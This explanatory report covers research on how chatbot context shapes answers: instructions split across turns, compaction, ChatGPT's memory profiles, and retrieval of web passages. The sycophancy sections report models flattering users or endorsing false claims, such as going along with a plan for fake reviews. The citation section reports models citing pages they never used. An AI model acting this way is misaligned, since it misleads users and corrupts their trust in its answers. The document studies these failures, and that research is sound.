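The experiment used 600 instructions from six types of task, each cut into pieces. In separate conversations, each of 15 models received the original instruction, all the pieces as a list in one message, and the pieces one at a time. The list was a check that cutting up the instruction had not lost information, and models scored on average 95.1 percent as well with it as with the original. When the pieces came one at a time, GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rephrasing it to fit the conversation. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out.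 The researchers ran every combination ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

The table shows the average scores of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, out of 100.

| Task | Original instruction | List in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Writing commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
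| Describing a table in a sentence | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces. On average, the models kept 61 percent of their original score, a relative drop of 39 percent. A figure caption in the paper gives the drop as 35 percent, but the detailed results support 39. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did no better than the rest. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instruction into two pieces was enough to lower scores.

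### Best-case ability and reliability

A lower average can mean that a model has become worse at a task or that its results have become more erratic. Laban and Hayashi separated the two by comparing the ten runs of each instruction. If *S* is the set of scores from those runs, then

$$\text{ability} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S)$$

$$\text{unreliability} = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

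Roughly the best tenth of runs score at or above the 90th percentile, and the worst tenth score below the 10th.

Suppose a model's 10th and 90th percentile scores on one summary are 70 and 90 when the request arrives all at once, and 35 and 85 when it arrives in pieces. Its ability, the 90th percentile score, has fallen by 5 points, but its unreliability, the gap between the two scores, has risen from 20 to 50. The real results followed this pattern, with ability falling by 16 percent on average and unreliability rising by 112 percent. In the split conversations, the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points.

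Most models could therefore still do the task, but less reliably. Someone who has only one conversation can't tell whether it was a good run or a bad one.

Making the choice of tokens less random did not solve the problem. When the software always picked the most likely token, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points for complete instructions but stayed at around 30 for split ones. The slight variation that remains at this setting can change an early reply, which can then change the rest of the conversation.

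### Why early guesses persist

Once "three hours" is in the conversation about snowballs, it stays in the context for every later reply. When the user mentions the melting, the model may adjust its old calculation instead of starting again. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered too soon, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their own earlier attempts. Long replies seemed to make this worse because they contain more assumptions that the model can confuse with the user's requirements. Replies from the reasoning models were 33 percent longer on average.

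Tasks that a model can finish piece by piece do not have this problem. When each message added two sentences to a document for translation, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they received the whole document at once. Later sentences rarely change how earlier ones should be translated, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

The number of messages may also do some harm by itself. *MARS-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presented identical sports commentary either as a 20-turn conversation or as a single message, and most models did worse with 20 turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro held up well, but it kept only 64.5 percent of its score in the experiment with split instructions. Replying before it had all the information was therefore probably a bigger problem for Gemini than the number of messages.

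The split conversations were artificial, with a simulated user who supplied one small piece at a time and always provided everything eventually. A real user might give several details at once, or object when the model assumes something wrong, and either could reduce the loss. Real users also forget details and change their minds, which could increase it. The researchers believe their figures understate the problem, but the experiment can't establish that. All the tasks were in English and had answers that a program or another model could score, so the results may not apply to creative writing or personal advice.

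### Contextual inertia

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the name "contextual inertia" to models' tendency to stick to their earlier reasoning after the user supplies new facts or corrections. They had GPT-4o rate how closely a model's final answer resembled its previous reply. The resemblance was usually strong, and about equally strong whether the final answer was right or wrong. The models seemed to reuse their earlier reasoning whether or not it was sound.

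GPT-4o also classified the causes of wrong final answers on problems that the models usually solved when given all the information at once. It attributed 70 to 90 percent of the errors to earlier replies and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. These percentages depend on one model's judgement of what caused another model's errors, and the tested models were small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

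A stronger test is to change the earlier replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* with five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They first repeated the experiment with split instructions and found that the loss in performance varied considerably with the task and the model. Models that did better on complete instructions sometimes lost as much or more when the instructions were split.

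They then kept the user's messages from the finished conversations but replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points out of 100. On a smaller set of conversations, the gain was 6.9 points, and it was 6.8 when they repeated "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the original reply. The benefit therefore came from removing the content of the replies, not from shortening the context.

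Earlier replies could still cause a much larger share of errors than the small average gain suggests, because the average covers all the conversations, including those that went well and those in which an earlier reply was useful. Li and colleagues also chose 237 conversations in which splitting the instruction had clearly hurt the result, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7 percent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score, though most replacements made no difference.

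Some of these improvements may be luck, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, and a failed conversation can turn out better just from being rerun. In a check with one model, Qwen3-14B, replacing replies helped more than rerunning the conversation unchanged, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the improvements.

*ToolTurns* (2026), another test, shows how hard it is to measure this in more realistic work. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 percent on opening requests and 68.6 percent on the second follow-up. But the follow-ups were different requests, and the model that judged the answers was not given the evidence gathered for earlier requests. The 6.1-point drop therefore does not isolate the effect of the conversation.

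### How far training repairs the loss

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* uses a model's performance on complete instructions to improve its performance on instructions split across messages. During training, the model earns a reward for a correct final answer, and a further reward if the original model would have been likely to write that answer given all the information in a single message.

With this training, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 kept 74 percent of its single-message score, up from 55 percent, averaged over four tasks. The loss disappeared in mathematics, the only subject the model had trained on. In programming, the share it kept rose from 53 to 60 percent, and in summarising long documents it did not improve. When the user began with wrong figures and then corrected them, the model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 66.9 to 82.2 percent after the training.

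Another approach is to train the model to wait. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first taught models to postpone the answer or ask for missing details. This alone made the models wait too often, so the researchers then trained each one to give its final answer the same probabilities when the details were spread over several messages as when they came in one. On mathematics, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message scores. This approach is less useful when the user's first message looks complete but contains an error, because the model has no reason to wait.

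Both methods suggest that much of the loss comes from behavior that training can change, since the models could already solve the problems. But both teams tested only small open models, so it remains unknown how well the methods work on the large models behind commercial chatbots.

### When the software removes or adds text

In the cases so far, the context contained what the user and the model wrote, plus filler that researchers added. A commercial service may also replace earlier turns with a summary, typically written by a model, in a process called compaction. The user may still see every original message on screen.

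Suppose a customer says early on that she has a toddler and doesn't want a heater with a hot surface. An hour later the software compacts the conversation to "The user wants a quiet heater for a small bedroom and has a budget of £60." The model can no longer take the toddler into account, because nothing in its context mentions one. It may recommend a heater with an exposed metal front, and the customer will probably think it ignored her. If she scrolls up, she will find her instruction, but she won't be able to tell from it that the model no longer has it.

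A summary can also preserve a mistake. If the model once assumed that the bedroom was small, the summary may record this as something the customer said. Later summaries may repeat it, and the model can no longer check it against the original exchange.

But shortening a context can also help. Du and colleagues had a model recite the relevant facts from a long text and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. When the original text included 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, another small model, from 35.5 to 66.7 percent on school mathematics. The model had the question when it selected the facts, whereas compaction happens before the user asks the next question, so it may remove a detail that seemed minor but turns out to be essential.

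Software can also add text. *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that estimates how relevant each of the user's earlier messages is and labels it "confirmed" or "uncertain" before the model writes its final answer. Average scores improved in all nine combinations of model and task. But the labels can be odd, and in one example the program marked a student's question itself, about the percentage of a class in a hip-hop group, as "uncertain". If a commercial service used this method, users would see their own messages without the labels.

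Anthropic inserted reminders into long chats with Claude in 2025. A reminder can get a chatbot to follow its instructions again when the system prompt is many thousands of tokens back. But the user did not write the reminder, and if it changes the chatbot's tone, nothing in the visible conversation explains why.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, which gives developers a reason to intervene in long conversations. The experiments on length and split instructions measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, so they do not show how large this effect is. Contextual inertia could contribute, since a model that has gone along with a harmful line of thought can treat its own earlier replies as a precedent. Testing this would require comparing responses to the same risky message at the end of short and long conversations, with and without the model's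 earlier replies.

### When to restate a request or start again

Users can't tell which parts of a conversation shaped the answer, even if they read all of it. To find the influential parts, Li and colleagues had to replay conversations with one reply changed at a time, which gave them alternative versions to compare that an ordinary user doesn't have.

Restating the request in the same conversation helps somewhat. Laban and Hayashi tested two ways of doing this on four of their tasks.

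| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces listed in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece at a time, with everything so far repeated in each message | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece at a time, with everything repeated in a final message | 76.6 | 66.5 |

A final message repeating every requirement recovered about half of the loss. The model then had all the information in one place, but its earlier wrong answers were still in the context. A new conversation would remove them, which is why the researchers recommend collecting the requirements into one message and starting again. The scores for the listed pieces suggest that this would recover most of the loss. A new conversation also gives the user another run, which may go better just by chance.

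The researchers suggest asking the chatbot to list everything the user has told it and pasting the list into a new conversation. The user should check the list first, because it may include the model's own assumptions or omit something that compaction removed. In the heater example, the customer would need to delete "small bedroom" and add back the mention of the toddler.

Starting a new conversation helps most when requirements have changed or arrived gradually, or when the model keeps repeating a mistake. It helps less when each request stands alone, such as translating separate sentences. It can also discard useful work, such as a correct calculation or a decision that took several messages to reach. If the service uses memory, some information from the old conversation may carry over into the new one.

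## ChatGPT's memory: answers shaped by a stored profile of the user

If memory is on, ChatGPT's software can give the model details from a user's earlier chats in a new conversation, even though the screen starts out empty. Someone who mentioned a toddler in March may therefore get different advice about heaters in November than a new user who asks the same question.

### From saved notes to a profile

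ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explained that users could ask the chatbot to remember something or let it pick up details itself. In one example, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the toddler's birthday card.

These notes missed a lot and went out of date, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of how the feature developed. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In August, the note would still describe the trip as upcoming.

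In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiles what seems useful from past chats, so the user no longer has to ask ChatGPT to remember it. For about a year this supplemented the saved notes, and in 2026 a new version became the basis of the whole memory system. It also revises what it has stored, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

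ChatGPT also draws on a wider range of material than it used to. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced that the default model introduced in May 2026 uses past chats, uploaded files and, if the user has connected it, Gmail. Paying users got this first, and free users got it in June with a smaller set of past chats.

A profile compiled in the background is harder to inspect than a list of notes. Users can read and correct a summary page, but it may omit details, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but does not delete the original chat, file or email.

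### How the profile enters a new conversation

Remembering something about a user does not change the model. The software stores text and puts it into the context of later conversations. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe the simplest version. If *m*₁ to *m*ₙ are the stored memories and *q* is the user's question, the model receives

$$p = [\,m_1, m_2, \dots, m_n \parallel q\,]$$

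where the double bar means that the software joins the two pieces of text. The memories usually go into the system prompt, for example as a list of bullet points. System prompts that users have extracted suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all tend to add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation.

ChatGPT can also search past chats for relevant information, though OpenAI says it does this only when it is likely to improve the answer. Memory can affect web searches as well. If a user has mentioned being vegetarian, ChatGPT may add that to its query when she asks for a restaurant, which affects the pages the model reads before answering.

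In the heater example, the background process could store a passing remark about the baby as a line of text. When the user asks about the heater in a new conversation, the software places that line before her question. If the line is wrong, because of a misunderstanding or because an outsider planted it, it can affect every later conversation in which the software inserts it.

### What users gain

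Some questions can't be answered well without personal details. OpenAI gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy so that the camera can control the flash automatically underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT writes a general checklist and leaves the diver to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it can draw on stored details of the diver's camera, housing and two types of flash, so it recommends a specific trigger and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both flashes. OpenAI chose this example to promote its product, but the second answer is clearly more useful.

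Memory can also make advice safer. The customer whose mention of a toddler was lost when the conversation was compacted would have been better off if the software had stored that fact and put it back. Memory can also save users from explaining an allergy or a disability every time, which they may be tired of doing.

OpenAI evaluates memory on whether ChatGPT recalls useful facts, follows the user's preferences and keeps its information current. These tests would detect a model that recommends a steakhouse to a vegetarian, but not one that has become too reluctant to tell the user she is wrong.

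That second failure is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user who needs correcting, or mirroring the user's views too much. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed several changes to the model's training, including a reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse "in some cases", but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Researchers have since tested memory's effect on sycophancy more systematically.

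### Personal advice with and without a user's history

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 38 students at American colleges. For two weeks, the students asked their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini. They sent an average of 90 messages each, and the average conversation was about 34,000 tokens long.

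The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. In all ten, readers had decided against the person telling the story. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite the stories so that any student could plausibly have sent them, and each ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full conversation, and with a memory profile that a model had generated from that conversation. GPT-4o judged the answers, and an answer counted as agreement sycophancy if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong. The table shows how often this happened without context and how many percentage points each kind of context added.

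| Model | No context | Full conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

These increases are in percentage points, although the paper writes them as percentages. With a memory profile, Gemini's rate would rise from 30 percent to about 75 percent, a relative increase of about 150 percent.

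The profiles had a larger effect than the conversations they came from, which is odd because a summary can't contain more information about the student than the original. One likely reason is that the researchers supplied each profile with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. The 45-point increase therefore measures the combined effect of a profile and an instruction, and a profile alone might have a smaller effect. The experiment on demographic facts in system prompts had the same weakness, because it also added an instruction along with the fact.

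Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user. The researchers tried unrelated, ChatGPT-generated conversations of the same length about factual questions and writing tasks. These added 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama's results are the least reliable because it produced gibberish with 38 percent of the students' conversations and 55 percent of the unrelated ones, and the researchers excluded those cases.

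The increases also come from a regression with separate terms for gender and politics, so they are estimates for students who were neither men nor liberal. Only eight of the 38 students fit that description. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or politics, so the figures for the whole group are probably similar, but the study could easily have missed a difference in a sample this small.

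The judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 81.5 percent of a sample of answers. Some disagreement with Reddit's readers is understandable, because they judged detailed stories and a shortened version may leave more room to side with the user. The shortening could raise the rates in every column, but it would not explain why a profile raised them further.

Jain and colleagues built simple profiles of their own because companies do not offer their memory features through the programming interfaces that researchers use. ChatGPT's memory may therefore behave differently from these profiles. GPT 5.1's result suggests that a model can receive a profile without becoming more agreeable, at least on these ten questions.

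### Political explanations

The same students also took part in a test of perspective sycophancy, in which a model adopts the user's viewpoint without necessarily praising or agreeing with the user. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible US government policy on subjects such as immigration, taxes and abortion. The students saw one explanation written with their conversation in the context and one written without it, in random order, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each matched their own politics. This test did not include memory profiles.

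Adding the conversation made no significant difference on average, but it seemed to matter when the model could work out the student's politics. The researchers had each model describe the student's political views and asked the students to rate the description. Students rated Claude's descriptions as reasonably accurate in 45 percent of cases and GPT 4.1 Mini's in 71 percent. Explanations written with context scored about a quarter to half a point closer to students' views when the students had rated the description as very accurate than when the model had declined to guess.

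This is weaker evidence than the results on personal advice. The analysis doesn't adjust for people who rate everything generously, and they could account for part of the pattern. The students rated the two explanations differently in 48 percent of pairs, but two explanations written without any context might also have received different ratings, because a model can propose a different policy each time. It is also debatable whether a conservative who asks for one possible tax policy and gets a conservative one has received a worse answer.

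### Telling deserved agreement from flattery

Counting every uncritical answer as sycophantic works only if the user is always wrong, but in ordinary conversations users are often right and the model should agree with them. In a study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore measured inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

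Their method first labels the user's claim as valid, partly valid, false, unsupported, contested, a matter of values, or a matter of personal experience that nobody else can check. A language model then sorts the reply into one of seven types, from a strong challenge to explicit endorsement. Fixed rules use the two labels to decide whether the reply is inappropriate agreement. Endorsing a false claim counts, but endorsing a valid one does not. Leaving out an important objection can also count.

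In one of the study's examples, a landlord ignored black mould until the tenant's daughter fell ill, and the tenant now plans to ruin the landlord's ratings with reviews from several accounts. A good reply can say that the anger is justified and still point out that reviews posted under several names are fake. A reply that sympathises and goes along with the plan is sycophantic, even though it is right about the anger.

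For the main experiment, the researchers used 3,298 test messages written by Claude 4.5 Opus, each in the voice of one of 953 invented people. Each message made a doubtful claim and used something about the person to make disagreement awkward, as when an expert in one field might claim authority in another. Fourteen models answered every message with different text placed before it, including one-paragraph profiles, chat histories of about 32,000 tokens, and technical text of about the same length.

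| Text placed before the test message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Somebody else's profile | +0.35 (not significant) |
| Matching person's chat history | +1.7 |
| Somebody else's chat history | +2.2 |
| Long technical text | −1.45 |
| Matching profile, then long technical text | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then matching chat history | +3.53 |

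A matching profile directly before the message raised the average rate from about 22 to 29 percent. All 14 models became more agreeable, with increases ranging from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect was smaller when 32,000 tokens of other text separated the profile from the message. This suggests that the risk is greatest at the start of a conversation, when little text comes between the stored profile and the user's first question.

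The chat histories are harder to interpret. Somebody else's history had slightly more effect than the user's own, but it should have had less if models simply adopted the views they found in the history. Length can't explain the effect either, because the technical text, a series of mathematics, science and programming questions, lowered the rate. Perhaps a long personal conversation makes a model's style more accommodating, whoever the conversation was with. A mixture with only about 10 percent personal conversation had a similar effect.

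How the user phrased the message mattered more than the profile did. Without any added context, models agreed inappropriately 34.2 percent of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 percent when the user invited it. The messages also differed in other ways, so the invitation may not explain the whole difference, but asking a chatbot for objections is easy.

### How far to trust the grader and the invented users

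Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies and discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels. The grading model matched their majority verdict on 275 replies. In the other 24, it marked inappropriate agreement where most of the researchers had not, so the study's overall rates are probably too high.

The differences between conditions are more reliable, because an equally strict grader adds about the same error to each condition. But the errors may differ if a profile makes a model's replies warmer without changing their substance, since a strict grader might flag more of them. The grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also one of the 14 models tested, though the researchers found no clear sign that it graded its own replies more leniently.

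The invented users are a bigger problem. Real profiles are patchy and mostly irrelevant to the question, whereas Claude wrote each test message around the traits in the matching profile. The researchers acknowledge that this probably exaggerates the effect. It also means the model may treat the profile as evidence for the user's claim. If a message relies on the user's standing as an engineer and the profile confirms the job, the claim looks a little more credible. Accepting a false claim for that reason would still be a mistake, but a different one from sycophancy. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which many people now use.

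The two studies have different weaknesses. Jain and colleagues used real people's conversations but asked questions unrelated to those conversations, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues invented people and tailored the questions to them. Both found that profiles made most models more agreeable, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure for models of this generation. Its size in ChatGPT is unknown. A seven-point increase on messages designed to provoke agreement could be much smaller on ordinary ones.

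### When personal details get in the way

A model can also misuse memory in ways other than flattery. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses the term over-personalisation for three problems: bringing up irrelevant personal details, giving nearly the same answer to different questions, and sycophancy. For example, a model might mention hiking in an answer about tax forms because the user once said they loved it.

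The study tested six models with four memory systems on 1,700 questions. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. These figures overstate the harm, because a model without memory has almost no way to mention irrelevant memories and so scores close to 100 on that part of the test. Comparing memory systems with one another is fairer. With GPT-4o-mini, a system that only searched past conversations scored 77.6 out of 100 for staying on topic, while MemU, which also builds summaries, scored 38.0. But the simpler system did worse than MemU on a separate test of remembering facts about the user.

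Part of the problem is that memory systems nearly always return something. Even when a question was unrelated to anything the user had said before, they retrieved many loosely related memories, which the model then had to ignore. Hu and colleagues tried filtering and compressing the memories, but this helped only somewhat and often made useful personalisation worse. OpenAI's rule against using memories just because they are available is sensible but evidently hard to follow.

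Pulipaka and colleagues report even higher failure rates. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53 percent for answers distorted by a memory from a different area of the user's life, and 97 percent for sycophantic answers. But they built the test by searching for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then keeping the hardest. The results therefore show that the problem exists in leading models, but provide little evidence of how often users encounter it.

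Their test also includes 100 questions that a model can answer well only by using a memory, so a model that ignores all its memories can't do well. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the harmful cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of helpful memories. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a system can tell when to ignore a memory, limit its influence, update it or use it. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) examined three widely used memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, and concluded that such systems may increase sycophancy.

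A model can personalise an answer without flattering the user. Jain and colleagues compare good advice to therapy, which is valuable largely because it exposes people to views other than their own. A model that remembers how a user sees herself could use that to correct her tactfully. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when a question calls for factual correction. This would suit a question about vaccines, but many questions call for both the profile and a correction. For example, someone asking about a medicine may need the model to remember an allergy and correct a false belief in the same answer.

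### The sources panel

Until 2026, ChatGPT users had little way of knowing which memories had gone into an answer. In January, OpenAI began listing past chats as sources when ChatGPT had used them in an answer, as Tom's Guide reported in *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*. At first, only Plus and Pro subscribers had this feature. On 5 May, OpenAI announced a broader feature, memory sources, for all ChatGPT models.

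When ChatGPT has personalised an answer, a Sources button may appear below it. The button opens a panel that can list past chats, saved memories, files, connected emails and custom instructions, which are directions the user has written for all conversations. Depending on the source, the user can open it, correct it, delete it or mark it as irrelevant. Someone who gets an unexpected warning about babies and heaters could find the note that caused it and remove it.

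OpenAI warns that the sources listed in the panel "may not show every factor that shaped an answer". If ChatGPT searches many past chats, for example, OpenAI says the panel may show only some of the most relevant ones. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) likewise described the feature as showing "some of the context". A user who finds only one harmless chat in the panel therefore can't conclude that nothing else influenced the answer.

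Many businesses already keep logs of what their AI systems retrieve, and VentureBeat pointed out that ChatGPT's partial list may not match those records. Malcolm Harkins of the security company HiddenLayer told the site that the feature was "directionally useful but insufficient on its own". Ordinary users have no such logs, so even a partial list is an improvement for them.

People who receive an answer through a shared link do not see the sources panel. There is good reason to hide it, since the sources might include a private email or a chat about an illness, but recipients then can't check whether the answer was fitted to somebody else's circumstances. If the diver shares the recommendation with a friend who owns a different camera, the friend can tell that it may not apply because it names the diver's equipment. The friend would have no such clue if memory had only made the answer more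 approving of the diver's plans. OpenAI could label shared answers as personalised without revealing the sources.

The panel also can't show what the answer would have been without the memories. A user can get some idea by asking the same question in a temporary chat, which does not create or update memories. Choosing "Unpersonalized" before the chat begins also leaves out existing memories and custom instructions, although OpenAI may still use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations. One comparison proves little, but if the answers are repeatedly critical of a plan in unpersonalised chats and favourable in normal ones, the stored profile is a likely reason.

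## Answers built on search results and retrieved documents

A chatbot that searches the web or a company's files reads pages that the user did not choose, even in an unpersonalised chat. The answer usually includes links to some of these pages, so it is easier to check than one that draws on a stored profile. But before the model answers, software selects which pages, and which parts of them, it receives.

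### From a question to a few passages

A conversational question often makes a poor search query, so a program or the model itself rewrites it. "Can I take it back?" might become "returns policy used heater". In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), the researchers had a model turn each question into two opposing statements, such as "Aspartame is safe" and "Aspartame is harmful", and searched Google for each. The two searches returned many, but not all, of the same pages.

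Web pages and manuals can be too long to insert whole, so the software cuts them into passages. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) cut Wikipedia articles into 100-token pieces and put the article's title at the start of each. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved text.) Wan and colleagues used overlapping 512-token pieces, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one would appear whole in the next.

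The software then scores how well each passage matches the question. Some methods count shared words and give rare words more weight. Others use a small model to convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. If *q* and *p* are the lists for the question and the passage, a common score is

$$\text{score}(q, p) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

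The top of the formula multiplies the numbers in the same position in each list and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. The highest possible score is 1. For the lists (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the bottom equals 1, so the score is 0.48 + 0.48, or 0.96. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers.

The software keeps the passages with the highest scores. A slower program may then compare them with the question more closely and reorder them, a step called reranking. Wallat and colleagues' system picked 30 passages by the words they shared with the question, reranked them and inserted the top five into the context with the question. Liu and colleagues found that a passage's position among the others can also affect the answer.

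### An exception just below the cut

In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot, "Can I return the heater I bought last week if I've used it?" The software scores five passages from the shop's website.

| Passage | Score |
|---|---|
| You can return anything you bought in the last 30 days, even if you have used it. | 0.82 |
| To return a used item, bring it to any branch with your receipt. | 0.80 |
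| Exception: for safety reasons, we do not take back heaters after anyone has plugged them in. | 0.79 |
| Refunds reach your bank account within five working days. | 0.61 |
| Unplug the heater before you clean it. | 0.40 |

If the operator sets the software to keep two passages, the chatbot tells the customer to bring the heater and her receipt to any branch. But the shop won't take it back. The passage containing the exception scored 0.01 too low to be kept, so the model never received it.

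The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not how much it matters to the answer. The exception may have scored lower only because it says "take back" and "plugged in" where the customer wrote "return" and "used". Keeping three passages would have solved the problem here, but another question might need six, and extra passages add irrelevant text that can lower accuracy. A good reranker might have moved the exception to the top, since it is the only passage about returning heaters.

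### When a page contradicts the model's training

A model also has knowledge from its training, which a retrieved page may contradict. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the outcome as a weighted sum. In simplified notation, each possible answer *y* gets the score

$$S(y) = \lambda\, s_{\text{memory}}(y) + (1 - \lambda)\, s_{\text{page}}(y)$$

and the model gives the answer with the highest total. The weight λ (lambda) is the share of influence that goes to what the model learned in training.

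Suppose someone asks who the pope is. The model's training gives "Francis" 4 points and "Leo" none, while a new web page gives "Leo" 6 points and "Francis" none. If λ, the weight on training, is 0.5, Leo wins 3 to 2. If λ is 0.7, Francis wins 2.8 to 1.8. In the experiments, models rely on training for well-known facts and on the page when they are unsure. The sum illustrates this pattern, though models do not literally carry it out.

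In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in a passage with another name, and models still gave the answer from their training 47 percent of the time, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them 96 percent of the time. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) attributes the lower rate in the earlier test to crude substitutions.

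Retrieved text can still mislead newer models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2 to 33.7 percent when the context contained a plausible contradiction. But a model that always favored its training over the context could not report later events, such as the election of a new pope. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that in 2025 ChatGPT was still naming Francis as pope after his death. How much a model should rely on retrieved text depends on whether that text or its training is correct, and the model often has no sure way to tell.

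### What makes a page convincing to a model

Retrieved pages can also contradict each other. Wan and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, a contentious question with two real web passages, one supporting "yes" and the other "no". The models had to answer using only these passages. A passage's win rate was the share of pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it, counting both orders of each pair.

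The researchers then edited the "yes" passages and compared the effect with that of an irrelevant addition, "Thanks for reading!" Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. Adding a line at the top that said the text was about the user's question raised the win rate substantially, although the line contained no evidence.

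The software had removed web addresses, publication dates and headings, so the models had no direct way to tell a medical journal from a blog. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models consistently preferred sources with a reputation for credibility. But repeating a claim could reverse that preference, and instructions in the prompt did not fully correct this. Repetition is weak evidence on the web, where ten sites may have copied the same press release.

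Asking a model which evidence it trusts is of little use. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, a model's ratings of individual passages bore little relation to its choices, and the newer study also found that models' stated preferences differed from their behaviour.

### Whether the cited page produced the sentence

A link beside a sentence suggests that the model took the sentence from the linked page. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the page supports the sentence, and faithful only if the page was also among the retrieved documents and influenced what the model wrote.

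A model asked for the capital of Germany might write "Berlin" from memory, then find a retrieved page that contains the word and cite it. Wallat and colleagues call this "post-rationalization". The citation is not faithful, because the model did not use the page to produce its answer. It is still correct if the page says that Berlin is the capital, but not if the page only praises the city's nightlife.

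To test whether a model cites documents without using their content, researchers ran Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations, on real questions from Google users. From each answer they took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. Because a bare phrase is not evidence for anything, if the model now cited the altered document for that phrase, it had probably matched the words without using the content.

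| Document to which the researchers added the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Document the model had rated relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

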